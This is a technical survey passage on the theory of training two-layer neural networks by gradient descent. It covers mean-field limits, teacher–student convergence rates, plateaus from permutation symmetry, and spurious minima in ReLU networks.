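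| Work | Activations | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, 2018 | Bounded, including sigmoids, with fixed readout weights | SGD follows the transport equation if N is much larger than the number of weights per neuron |
| Sirignano and Spiliopoulos | Bounded with two continuous derivatives, such as the logistic function and tanh | SGD follows the transport equation as N goes to infinity |
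| Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden | Differentiable, with input weights confined to a closed surface | Formal arguments for the limit, the size of the error and global convergence |
| Chizat and Bach | Sigmoids, and the ReLU with changed variables | Global convergence, under conditions on the start and the flow |
| Mei and colleagues, 2019 | Bounded, including sigmoids, with fixed or trainable readout weights | The width needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs |

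Mei and colleagues also ran simulations in 2018 with an ordinary ReLU, training the biases and readout weights too. With 320 inputs and 800 neurons, the loss had long flat stretches before it became very small, and the mean-field equations reproduced this well.

All five works concern networks with a single hidden layer, where the basic unit is one neuron. For networks with more layers, the limit in *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) depends instead on whole paths of weights from the input to the output.

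### What global convergence requires

In the mean-field limit, the loss is a convex function of the density ρ. The output is an average over ρ, so mixing two densities mixes their outputs in the same proportions, and the square loss is convex in the output. Gradient descent can still end at a bad point, because it has to move each neuron continuously from where it is and so can't mix densities freely. In the absolute-value example, moving some neurons from w = 1 to w = −1 would lower the loss, but gradient descent can't move any of them there.

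The density stops changing when the velocity is zero wherever there are neurons. For the loss to be at its minimum, there must also be no empty region where adding a neuron would lower it. Chizat and Bach ensure this second requirement is met by placing a condition on the initial weights. For a sigmoid network, it is enough to set every readout weight to zero and spread the input weights so widely that every region of weight space contains some neurons.

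Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden explain why this works by assuming that training settles at a density that isn't optimal. Some neuron's output must then still correlate with the residual. Let

G(w) = E[r σ(w·x)]

be this correlation for a neuron with input weights w, and suppose that it has a positive peak at w₁. The one-neuron equations become da/dt = G(w) and dw/dt = a∇G(w). A neuron near w₁ with a positive readout weight climbs towards the peak, and its readout weight keeps increasing. If the readout weight is negative, the neuron first moves away, but G is positive there, so a neuron that starts close enough to the peak gets a positive readout weight before it has gone far and then turns back. In both cases the readout weights near w₁ continue to grow, so training hasn't settled after all. The same argument works with the signs reversed if G has a negative trough.

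The argument works only if there are always some neurons near w₁. A continuous flow can thin out the neurons in a region but can't remove them all in finite time. It is therefore enough for the neurons to cover the whole space at the start, though this is impossible in a finite network.

Both proofs also assume that the density converges. Chizat and Bach could not rule out that it never does, though they considered this unlikely in practice, and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden note that some weights might grow without limit. Neither result gives how many neurons are enough for a finite network.

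In experiments, a modest surplus of neurons was often enough for training to succeed. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks on labels from a teacher network with 4 neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. The failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because finite networks can have spurious minima that are absent in the infinite-width limit.

Adding noise to the updates removes the need for a spread-out start, because the noise spreads the neurons. Mei and colleagues proved in 2018 that noisy SGD with a penalty on large weights approaches the lowest loss for a broad class of smooth, bounded activations. The time this takes doesn't depend on the number of neurons, but it may grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron.

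### How wide and for how long

The limit describes a finite network well only for a limited time. In the 2019 bound of Mei and colleagues, the gap between the loss of a network with N neurons and the mean-field prediction is at most about

K e^(KT) √(log N / N),

plus a term that vanishes with the step size. Here T is the training time and K is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Small differences between the network and its limit can grow during training, which is where the exponential comes from.

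With K = 1 and fixed readout weights, each extra unit of time multiplies the required width by about e² = 7.4, so going from T = 1 to T = 10 multiplies it by about 66 million. If the readout weights are trainable, the exponent is KT³, and going from T = 1 to T = 2 multiplies the width by about 1.2 million.

The simulations with 800 neurons show that these bounds can be very pessimistic. But the 2018 paper says the exponential probably can't be removed in general, because its theorem also covers unstable training, in which tiny differences do grow exponentially.

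Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden give a more optimistic estimate. At any fixed time, the output of a network of N neurons differs from the infinitely wide limit by about 1/√N, and under some conditions the difference shrinks to about 1/N late in training. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the difference would fall from 1% to 0.01%. Their derivation is formal rather than rigorous, and it assumes that the limiting network converges.

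Long searches are a particular problem for the proved bounds. With an activation such as z² exp(−z²), whose information exponent is 4, the time a neuron takes to find its teacher grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The width in the bound then grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even though the constant K doesn't depend on that number.

The factor of 1/N in the output also affects how far the neurons move during training. If the output is scaled up enough, the neurons can fit the labels while hardly moving, and the network approaches the kernel limit, in which it behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

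### Neurons trained one at a time

If each neuron responds only to the field, training the neurons separately should still produce the same network. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tested this in *Mean field sequence* (April 2026) on a wide two-layer network with two inputs and a piecewise linear version of tanh as the activation. They plotted each neuron as a point in the plane, using its two input weights as coordinates, and after training the points formed a cloverleaf.

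Vaintrob and Greenspan then took 2,048 new neurons with random starting weights and trained each one alone against the output of the finished network, which stayed fixed, so the new neurons never interacted. When they combined these neurons into a network, the points formed the same cloverleaf, and its loss was very similar to the original network's.

Whether the new neurons lined up with the background cloud of neurons depended on the cloud. In a second test, the network was closer to the kernel limit and its cloud was less structured, and the new neurons didn't line up with it.

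Physicists call the property behind the first result self-consistency. The field determines how a neuron behaves, and the neurons together produce the field. A bakery responds to the price of flour without noticeably changing it, but the price depends on all the bakeries together. Let ρ_f be the distribution of neurons that results from training them separately against a background f. The background is self-consistent if

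f(x) = average of aσ(w·x) over ρ_f,

so that the separately trained neurons reproduce the function they trained against. In the second test, this condition failed.

In the noiseless mean-field equations, the finished network in the absolute-value example leaves no residual, so a new neuron would stay wherever it started. It would end up like the others only if it trained against the background's whole history. A finished network can shape new neurons only if some residual remains, for example because a penalty on large weights prevents a perfect fit. Vaintrob and Greenspan left the details of their training procedure for a later post, so it isn't clear how much the result depends on those details.

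The experiment also doesn't show how to build a network from neurons that train alone, because each neuron needed the output of a network whose neurons had already trained together. The single-neuron problem is simple once this background is known, but finding it requires solving the problem for the whole network.

Theorists can sometimes solve the self-consistency equation directly. Vaintrob and Greenspan cite work by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel on two-layer networks that learn modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. These three predicted from theory how the neurons' weights would be distributed at infinite width, and experiments confirmed the prediction at large but realistic widths. The networks learned by Bayesian sampling rather than ordinary gradient descent. Bayesian sampling draws weights at random, with a preference for low loss.

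Vaintrob and Greenspan expect the approach to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. In their view, real networks are never wide enough to be in the mean-field limit, so the useful question is which of a network's mechanisms look like those of the limit.

### Finite networks that split into single neurons

Some finite networks come close to splitting into separate one-neuron problems without any background from a finished network. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study labels that are a sum of P teacher neurons,

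y = Σ aₚ σ(vₚ·x),

with Gaussian inputs. The teachers' weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and their strengths aₚ are positive and can differ greatly. The activation is even, with an information exponent above 2, so the exponent is at least 4. The student is also a sum of neurons, but the readout weight of each one is the squared length of its own weight vector. All the student's weights start extremely small.

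The simplest case is σ = h₄, the fourth Hermite polynomial. Let m be the overlap between a student neuron's direction and one of the teachers, which has strength a. While m is small, it grows from its starting value m₀ just as for a lone neuron with an information exponent of 4:

m² = 1/(1/m₀² − 8at),

which becomes large near the time

T = 1/(8a m₀²).

With 10,000 inputs, a typical m₀² is 0.0001. After 90% of the time T, m² has risen only to 0.001, and after 99% it is still only 0.01. The student's weight vector then turns toward the teacher's very quickly. It grows only after it points in the right direction, so the loss stays almost flat and then suddenly drops.

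The same sharp rise helps keep two student neurons from learning the same teacher. Suppose their squared overlaps with one teacher start at 0.0001 and 0.00008. When the first reaches 1, the second is still only about 0.0004. The first neuron's output then cancels that teacher's contribution to the residual, so the second neuron is no longer drawn toward that teacher and can align with another. With an information exponent of 2, both squared overlaps would grow by the same factor, and the second would be about 0.8 when the first reached 1.

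Before a student neuron finds its teacher, its output is too small to affect the other students. Afterwards, its main effect on them is to remove that teacher from the problem. Ren and colleagues prove that this also holds for one-pass SGD if the steps are small enough. The order in which the teachers are learned depends on their strengths and on how much the student neurons happen to overlap with them at the start. For h₄, the next pair to match is the remaining student and teacher with the largest a m₀², where a is the teacher's strength and m₀ is the pair's initial overlap. A teacher half as strong as another is therefore learned first if its best student starts with three times the squared overlap.

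### Many jumps that form a smooth curve

The loss of large networks often falls smoothly, as a power of the training time or the amount of data, even when individual abilities appear suddenly. Ren and colleagues show how a sum of sudden drops can produce such a curve. If the student neurons don't interact at all, then apart from a constant factor,

L(t) = Σ aₚ², summed over the teachers with Tₚ > t,

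where Tₚ is the time at which the student learns teacher p.

Suppose that the strengths follow a power law, aₚ = p^(−β) with β above ½, and that all the relevant starting overlaps are equal. The student then learns teacher p at a time proportional to p^β. The teachers it hasn't learned yet contribute about p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1) to the loss. Expressing p in terms of t gives

L(t) ∝ t^(−(2β−1)/β).

For β = 1, the strengths are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and the loss should fall like 1/t. The unit of time in the table is the time the student takes to learn the first teacher.

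| Time | Teachers learned | Loss from the formula | 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.395 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.221 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00995 | 0.01 |

The first drop lowers the loss from 1.645 to 0.645, which is easy to see on a graph. The hundredth lowers it by 0.0001, about 1% of the remaining loss, so the curve looks smooth by then.

Each student neuron can learn only one teacher, so the curve flattens once all the student's neurons are used. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a student with M neurons learns the M strongest teachers, which leaves a loss proportional to M^(1−2β). For β = 1, doubling the number of neurons halves this remaining loss.

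Here the single-neuron theory applies to a network almost unchanged. With a small enough step size, the number of examples needed grows with the input dimension d as d^(k−1), where k is the information exponent, just as it does for one neuron on the sphere. There are further factors that depend on the number of teachers and their strengths. The student needs only about log P times as many neurons as the teachers it is to learn, far fewer than the mean-field bounds require.

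However, the theorem's conditions imply that the number of inputs, d, must grow at least as fast as P²⁴ for the student to learn all P teachers. For ten teachers, that is 10²⁴ inputs, ignoring constants. Ren and colleagues' simulations used 1,024 teachers and only 2,048 inputs, with gradient descent on the population loss and β = 0.8. The theory predicts that the best loss achievable with an amount of computation C falls as C^(−1/3). The simulated curve was only slightly steeper, so the scaling law seems to hold well beyond the conditions of the proof.

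The restriction on the activation is harder to remove, and it excludes both ReLU and sigmoid neurons. Neither activation is an even function, and both have information exponent k = 1. While the student's outputs are small, a teacher with strength aₚ attracts a student neuron with a force proportional to aₚmₚ^(k−1), where mₚ is their overlap. For k = 4, if two teachers are equally strong but one has twice the overlap, it pulls eight times as hard, so one teacher's pull soon dominates for each student neuron. For k = 1, the force doesn't depend on the overlap. The teachers together pull every student neuron along Σ aₚvₚ, wherever it starts, so ReLU or sigmoid students with very small weights first turn in the same direction. They can match different teachers only after they have begun to interact.

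## Learning one neuron with more neurons than needed, from 2020

Xu and Du proved in 2023 that extra ReLU students can make learning a single teacher exponentially slower, even though small students first turn together toward the right direction.

The teacher is a ReLU neuron with weights v of length 1, the inputs are Gaussian, and the student is a sum of n ReLU neurons with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Several student neurons can match the teacher together. For example, the outputs of neurons with weights ⅓v and ⅔v add up to the teacher's output. Yet the loss falls like e^(−t) with one student neuron and only like 1/t³ with two or more. Xu and Du proved the 1/t³ upper bound for gradient descent from small random weights and the matching lower bound for gradient flow.

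The theorem requires extremely small starting weights, with a standard deviation of order n^(−4226)/√d. For a student with two neurons, this is below 10^(−1272), far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to store. But in experiments with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slowdown appeared for every student with more than one neuron.

### Three phases

The proof divides training into three phases:

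- **Directions.** While their outputs are still small, the students turn towards the teacher almost independently. By the end of this phase, all the angles are small and the students' components along v are within a factor of two of each other.
- **Total length.** The students grow until their components along v add up to almost 1. Each student closes the gap at a rate of about ½, so n students close it at a rate of n/2. Two students are therefore twice as fast as one in this phase.
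- **Disagreements.** The students still point in slightly different directions, and these differences fade very slowly.

A simplified version of an example by Xu and Du shows why the last phase is slow. Let two students sit symmetrically on either side of the teacher:

w₁ = ½v + λu and w₂ = ½v − λu,

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. The two weight vectors add up to v, so the combined output is correct on every input that activates both students or neither. The only errors are on inputs that activate exactly one student. These lie in a thin wedge along the boundary between the teacher's active and inactive inputs.

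The wedge contains a fraction of about 4λ/π of the inputs, and the errors there are of order λ. The loss is therefore of order λ × λ² = λ³. More exactly, for small λ,

F ≈ 4λ³/(3π) and dλ/dt ≈ −(2/π)λ².

The solution is 1/λ = 1/λ₀ + 2t/π. After a long time λ is close to π/(2t), and the loss is close to π²/(6t³).

A single student neuron whose weights are slightly wrong makes errors on about half of all inputs, rather than only on those in a thin wedge. Its loss is proportional to the square of the error in its weights and its gradient is proportional to that error, so it converges exponentially. The table compares how long each thousandfold drop in the loss takes.

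| Drop in loss | One student | Two students |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 | 106 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 1,060 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² | 6.9 | 10,600 |

In the last row, with a step size of 0.1, one neuron takes 69 steps and two neurons take 106,000. So the one-neuron rate doesn't hold even for two neurons learning the same target. But the slowdown matters mainly when the loss has to be very small. A neuron with zero weights has a loss of 0.25, so getting to 10⁻³ already removes 99.6% of it.

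Replacing the two student neurons with one neuron whose weights are w₁ + w₂ would immediately reduce the loss to zero, but gradient descent can't make such a jump.

### From the example to random starts

For n students, Xu and Du measure the disagreement with

Z = Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, summed over all pairs of students,

where zᵢ is the part of wᵢ perpendicular to v. In the example, Z = 2λ. They show that Z falls at a rate of at most a constant times Z², so it can't shrink faster than 1/t. They also show that the loss is at least a constant times Z³, which gives the lower bound of 1/t³.

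The upper bound comes from the gradient. In the last phase, its length is at least a constant times F^(2/3), so under gradient flow

dF/dt ≤ −cF^(4/3)

for some positive c. It follows that F^(−1/3) grows at least linearly with time, and F falls at least as fast as 1/t³. The bound also limits how far the students move during this phase, which keeps them away from zero weights, where the loss has a kink.

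Some special initializations avoid the slowdown because Z is zero. If every student points along v, only the total length has to change. If all the students are identical, they behave like one neuron learning a teacher with weights v/n, with a step size n times larger. Convergence is exponential in both cases, but a random initialization has zero probability of producing either one. Nearly identical students become less alike during training because gradient flow separates the directions of their perpendicular parts.

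### Longer steps and narrower data

The slow rate also depends on using a fixed step size. In *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024) occasionally take a long step, with a step size equal to the remaining loss divided by the squared length of the gradient. In the symmetric example, that step size is π/(6λ), so it grows as the students become more alike. Each long step reduces λ by a third, and six of them reduce the loss more than a thousandfold.

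Such a long step generally overshoots in directions where the loss is steep, such as those that change the total length of the students' weights. Davis and colleagues therefore take many ordinary steps between the long ones, 100 in their experiment with two students and 100 inputs. They proved that if the method starts close enough to a solution, the number of steps it needs to get within a distance ε of a solution grows only like the square of log(1/ε). The method requires knowing the lowest possible loss, which is zero here.

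With other inputs, ordinary gradient flow can converge exponentially. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) trained both layers of a network of any width on a finite set of inputs, all within 45 degrees of the teacher's weight vector. Students with positive readout weights move close together in direction and become active on every input, while those with negative readout weights become inactive on every input. No training input then lies between the boundaries of two active students, so the network is linear on the data and the students' weight vectors don't have to point in exactly the same direction. They proved that the loss falls exponentially, even though the angles between the active students generally don't shrink to zero.

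The wedge should eventually be empty for any finite training set. In the symmetric example with 1,000 Gaussian inputs, this would happen when the loss reaches about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the slow phase could still be very long.

### A faster start with quadratic neurons

Extra neurons can also speed up training. In *Understanding How Over-Parametrization Leads to Acceleration*, Wang and Abernethy (2020) trained students with 1, 3 and 10 neurons on labels from one teacher, using the activation z², whose information exponent is 2. When the initial weights were small, the loss barely changed at first and then fell quickly. The flat stage was shorter for students with more neurons.

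In this stage the neurons hardly interact, and each one's component along the teacher grows exponentially at about the same rate. With K neurons, the combined component (the square root of the sum of squares) starts about √K times larger than with one neuron. In the main experiment, with 10 inputs and a step size of 0.001, a typical single neuron would need roughly 1,900 steps to reach the teacher's length if it kept growing at its initial rate, and using ten neurons would save about 380 of those steps.

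A larger effective step size doesn't explain the difference. Wang and Abernethy tried ten step sizes and found that 0.2 was roughly the best for all three students. The larger students were still faster. Wang and Abernethy's analysis assumes the interactions are negligible, which they checked in simulations but didn't prove.

This doesn't conflict with the result for ReLU neurons, because the speed-up comes at the beginning of training and the slowdown at the end. Quadratic neurons can have both. Suppose one student already matches the teacher and another has small weights εu, with u perpendicular to v. The network's output is

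(v·x)² + ε²(u·x)².

The error is proportional to ε², the loss to ε⁴ and the gradient to ε³. Gradient flow therefore shrinks ε like 1/√t and the loss like 1/t².

Wang and Abernethy also state that convergence in the final stage is exponential for any number of students, but this example shows that this can't be true in general. In *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (2023), Xiong, Ding and Du proved a lower bound of order 1/T² after T steps for a closely related problem, in which gradient descent learns a matrix as a product XXᵀ and X has more columns than necessary. Small starting weights keep ε small, so the slow stage may begin only when the loss is already very low.

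### Sigmoid neurons

Two sigmoid student neurons can't reproduce one teacher neuron by splitting its weights between them, because halving the weights changes the shape of the curve. In earlier work with sums of error-function neurons, the weights of surplus student neurons shrank to zero. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (Richert, Worschech and Rosenow, 2021) rescaled the student's output so that several neurons could each copy the same teacher neuron in full.

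If two such student neurons have weights v + δ and v − δ, their first-order errors cancel in the average, leaving an error of order ‖δ‖². The loss then falls like 1/t², as with quadratic neurons. Richert and colleagues found this rate in numerical solutions of the averaged equations for two teacher neurons, and derived it for a student network with four neurons. With exactly two student neurons, the loss fell exponentially.

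Surplus neurons helped when the labels were noisy. With two teachers and a fixed step size, the final error was roughly proportional to 1/K for students with K = 2, 4 and 6 neurons. At least part of this gain may come from smaller steps, since the rescaling also divides each neuron's updates by K.

### Which solution SGD finds

A student with surplus neurons has many ways to fit the same target, and two papers from 2026 examine which one training finds. Their teacher is linear, with labels a·x, so fitting it takes two ReLU neurons:

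a·x = max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x).

Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, trained both layers of a student with two neurons on Gaussian inputs. They proved that training converges exponentially from small random weights if the readout weights start with opposite signs and the number of examples is at least a constant times the number of inputs. Training can fail from larger starting weights. For example, if the neurons start with weights 2a and a, and readout weights 1 and −1, they fit all the positive labels, but neither is active on the inputs with negative labels, so training stops.

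With four or more neurons, the solution is no longer unique. For the teacher a = (1, 0), one pair of opposite neurons can compute ½x₁ + ½x₂ and another pair ½x₁ − ½x₂. Their sum is exactly x₁, although every neuron points 45 degrees away from the teacher's line. The error is zero on every input, so SGD that starts there never changes the weights. Similarly, in a run with four neurons, Tinaz and colleagues observed that no neuron lined up with the teacher, but the weights of each sign group added up to a or −a.

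Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved that small enough initial weights lead to a different solution, in which every neuron points almost exactly along a or −a, depending on the sign of its readout weight. The network fits the teacher as accurately as desired. SGD trains both layers, using one example at a time from a fixed Gaussian training set. The theorem holds for any width of at least two, but it requires at least a quarter of the readout weights to be positive and at least a quarter to be negative, and every neuron to start within 120 degrees of its final direction.

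While the network's output is still tiny, the linear teacher pulls on each neuron equally hard whatever its angle. Let A be the size of the neuron's readout weight and B the component of its input weights in its final direction. On average, they follow

dA/dt = cB and dB/dt = cA,

where c is the same for all neurons. The sum A + B grows exponentially and the difference A − B shrinks, while the perpendicular part of the weights hardly changes. Each neuron therefore lines up with the teacher before the network begins to fit the labels.

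A second theorem shows that among neurons with the same readout sign, each neuron's final contribution is nearly proportional to its starting value of (A + B)². Suppose two neurons start with readout weights and input weight vectors of size 1 (in some small unit), and the first points in the final direction while the second is perpendicular to it. Then (A + B)² is 4 for the first neuron and 1 for the second, so they end with about 80% and about 20% of the output. Tsikouras and colleagues tested this prediction in 20 runs each with 4, 16 and 64 neurons. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at every width.

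These theorems describe the network at a finite time and don't give its convergence rate afterwards. Tsikouras and colleagues show that near an aligned solution with surplus neurons, the loss in some directions grows only like the cube of the distance, as it does for two ReLU students of one teacher. They leave open whether training slows down in the same way.

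## Targets made of two or more neurons, 2018 to 2026

When two student neurons learn one teacher neuron, their weight vectors can both end up pointing in the same direction. If the teacher has two neurons, the students have to become different, and the loss doesn't determine which student should match which teacher neuron. Swapping two students' weights leaves the network's output unchanged, a property called permutation symmetry. A target made of k different neurons therefore has k! equally good solutions for k students, which is 2 for two neurons and 720 for six.

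The symmetry also slows training. Two students with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical. From a random start, gradient descent has to amplify the small difference between the students' weights.

### Plateaus in sigmoid networks

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines*, applied the averaged equations to networks that add up the outputs of several sigmoid neurons. The delay is easy to calculate for two student neurons with error-function activations, learning from two teacher neurons whose weight vectors, v₁ and v₂, are perpendicular and have length 1. With a small step size η, the students first approach a point where both of their weight vectors equal 0.408(v₁ + v₂). The loss there is 0.0116, which is 96.5% lower than the loss of 0.333 at zero weights.

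That point is a saddle. A difference between the students along v₁ − v₂ grows there at the rate 0.066η, so a tenfold increase takes about 35/η examples per input. The loss plateaus until the difference is large. Each student then turns towards a different teacher, which physicists call specialization. Barber and colleagues, in *Finite-Size Effects in On-Line Learning of Multilayer Neural Networks*, describe the same pattern for any number of teacher neurons. The error typically falls quickly at first, and training then enters a phase in which the students are almost perfectly symmetric.

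Surplus student neurons lengthen the plateau in the rescaled networks of Richert and colleagues. Its length is proportional to the number of student neurons, because the rescaling shrinks each neuron's updates. Its height doesn't depend on that number, because identical student neurons act as one.

The length of a plateau depends on the algorithm as well as the target. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry and leave the plateau as the teachers' weight vectors become more correlated. With natural gradient descent, which corrects each step for how strongly the weights affect the output, the plateau disappeared in the limit of a small step size. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* derives another update rule that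 greatly shortens the plateau.

### A second direction with a fainter signal

The plateau also occurs with ReLU neurons, although a single ReLU neuron has an information exponent of 1 and is easy to find. Li and colleagues studied two ReLU students learning from two ReLU teachers whose weight vectors have length 1, using Gaussian inputs and gradient flow on the population loss.

Two directions describe this target. One is the bisector, midway between the teachers, and the other is the splitting direction, along v₁ − v₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the input's components in these directions. If the teachers are perpendicular, the label is

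y = (z₁ + max(|z₁|, |z₂|))/√2.

Reversing the sign of z₂ only swaps the two teachers, so the label stays the same. The label therefore has no term linear in z₂, not even one multiplied by a function of z₁. A student can detect the bisector from a linear signal, but the splitting direction first appears in a quadratic signal.

Leap complexity, which Abbe and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the information exponent to targets with several directions. Each new direction first appears at some Hermite degree, given the directions the student has already found, and the target's leap is the largest of these degrees. For the sum of two ReLUs, the bisector has degree 1 and the splitting direction has degree 2, so the leap is 2. The absolute value is an extreme case with no linear signal.

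### The landscape of two ReLU neurons

Tian conjectured in 2017 that the loss has no spurious minima when two ReLU students are trained to match two ReLU teachers. A year later, Wu, Luo and Lee proved this for perpendicular teachers, but only for students whose weight vectors have length 1. Li and colleagues removed the length restriction and allowed any angle between the teachers up to 90 degrees. They proved that every point where the gradient is zero and both students are nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle.

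They also gave formulas for all these points. For perpendicular teachers, the formulas lead to the following losses, compared with 0.659 for zero weights.

| Position of the students | Loss |
|---|---|
| One on each teacher | 0 |
| Outside the teachers' plane, each 29° from the bisector, on opposite sides | 0.074 |
| One along the bisector with length 1.511, one opposite it with length 0.097 | 0.086 |
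| Both along the bisector, with lengths that add up to 1.511 | 0.089 |
| Both opposite the bisector, with lengths that add up to 0.097 | 0.657 |

If α is the angle between the teachers, the total length of two students on the bisector is

(2/π)[(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)].

This is 1.511 at 90 degrees, or about 0.755 for each student if they are equal. Together they compute the same function as the best single neuron for this target. That point is the global minimum of the loss for one neuron, but it becomes a saddle when the neuron is split in two.

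The reason is that tilting two equal students slightly in opposite directions, towards v₁ and v₂, lowers the loss. As with two students of one teacher, the tilt changes their combined output only in a thin wedge along the boundary of their active region. The output there can only rise, because the ReLU is convex. At the boundary z₁ is zero, so before the tilt the students output 0 while the labels were |z₂|/√2. Raising the output therefore brings it closer to the labels.

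With a single teacher, the labels at the boundary are zero, so the same tilt raises the loss and gradient descent does not push the students apart.

### Collapse and separation

The theorem excludes points where a student's weights are all zero, because the loss isn't smooth there. But Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from almost every starting point keeps both students away from zero at all finite times and converges to the two teachers, in either order.

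From small random weights, both students first line up with the bisector, almost as if each were training alone, before their lengths change much. This requires the teachers to be less than about 127.5 degrees apart, because beyond that angle the bisector no longer attracts a very short student.

The students then grow. If their lengths are r₁ and r₂, and the total length at the saddle is r₊,

d(r₁ + r₂)/dt = r₊ − (r₁ + r₂).

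The gap shrinks like e^(−t), so the total reaches 99% of its final value after about 4.6 units of time. The difference between the two lengths stays constant, so it remains small if both students start short.

Near the saddle, the separation between the students grows exponentially at the rate

μ = 4 sin(α/2)/(πr₊).

For perpendicular teachers, μ is 0.596, so a tenfold increase takes 3.9 units of time. This growth is about nine times as fast as in the error-function example. μ falls to 0.170 at 30 degrees and to 0.056 at 10 degrees, in line with the longer plateaus that Inoue and colleagues found for correlated sigmoid teachers. Differences perpendicular to the teachers' plane also grow, but half as fast.

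Some of the separation happens before the students reach the saddle. While a student has length r, its component along the splitting direction grows at a rate inversely proportional to r. An initial separation a between students of initial length r₀ therefore reaches about a/r₀^μ by the time they arrive. Growth at the rate μ from there gives an escape time of about

(1/μ) ln(1/a) − ln(1/r₀).

Li and colleagues proved this formula up to a bounded error. Their proof requires the students to start with very small weights of similar length, on opposite sides of the bisector and with sufficient separation. Small enough random weights meet these conditions with a probability that doesn't shrink as the number of inputs d grows. No proof yet covers nearly all random starts.

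If each starting weight has a fixed typical size, the formula predicts that the escape time grows with d as ½ ln d, so a hundred times as many inputs add 2.3 units of time. In simulations, the fitted coefficients of ln d were between 0.48 and 0.55. The time from the separation to the final solution hardly depended on d. For two neurons, then, the symmetry slows training but doesn't stop it from succeeding.

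### Spurious minima from six neurons

Gradient descent can get permanently stuck when the target has more neurons. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied ReLU student networks with the same number of neurons, k, as the teacher. They proved that spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20 when the teacher's neurons are perpendicular and have length 1. The inputs are Gaussian and the student can fit the labels exactly. Under those two conditions, a single neuron without a bias has no spurious minima.

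Nobody had a formula for these minima, so Safran and Shamir found them by running gradient descent. When a run stopped at a positive loss, they used a computer to check, with guaranteed precision, that the gradient was tiny and the loss curved upwards in every direction. Together these imply that a true minimum lies very close by. Sontag and Sussmann had used a similar argument for their tanh neuron in 1989.

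They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of teacher and student sizes up to 20. The table shows how often a run ended at a spurious minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Same number of students | One extra | Two extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% | 0% |

Every run succeeded with fewer than six teachers, but 94% failed with 20 teachers and 20 students. Adding one extra student neuron helped less as the networks grew, and with 19 teachers and 20 students, 49.1% of runs still failed. The result also holds with more inputs than teachers, and for nearly all randomly chosen teachers when there are enough inputs.

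At the minimum with six neurons, five students each nearly match a different teacher, with a component of 0.987 along that teacher and 0.308 along the sixth. The remaining student points away from the sixth teacher, with a component of −0.60 along it and 0.22 along each of the other five.

The students' weights along the sixth teacher add up to −0.60 + 5 × 0.308 = 0.94, close to the correct total of 1. The total along each of the other teachers is 1.01. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, these totals make the linear part of the network almost right, and the remaining error comes mainly from the absolute values. The loss is 0.025, which leaves about 2.5% of the variance of the labels unexplained, so a trapped network can be quite accurate even though one of its neurons points the wrong way.

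### Families of minima

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that these minima form families according to how many students are anti-aligned, meaning they point away from a teacher. The weights of the other students compensate, which holds the anti-aligned ones in place. More anti-aligned students require more compensation, and with too many the arrangement becomes unstable.

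Within a family, all the anti-aligned students have the same overlaps, and so do all the aligned ones. This reduces the equations for a minimum to a small set that doesn't depend on the number of inputs. Solving them gives a separate predicted loss for each family, and in simulations the final losses clustered tightly around these values.

Huang and colleagues ran the averaged equations from 10,000 random starts with 17 perpendicular teachers and 17, 18 or 19 students.

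| Anti-aligned students | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

These families account for 96%, 81% and nearly all of the runs respectively. Adding one extra neuron removed the family with a single anti-aligned student, but families with two or more remained. With two extra neurons, a few runs still failed, which Safran and Shamir had not seen in their smaller experiment.

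The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. In Huang and colleagues' separate comparison of training methods, also with 10,000 starts, ordinary gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% of runs. The last figure, for 19 students, is well below the 99.63% in the table. When the readout weights were also trainable, the success rate with 19 students was 99.48%.

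### How an extra neuron opens a way out

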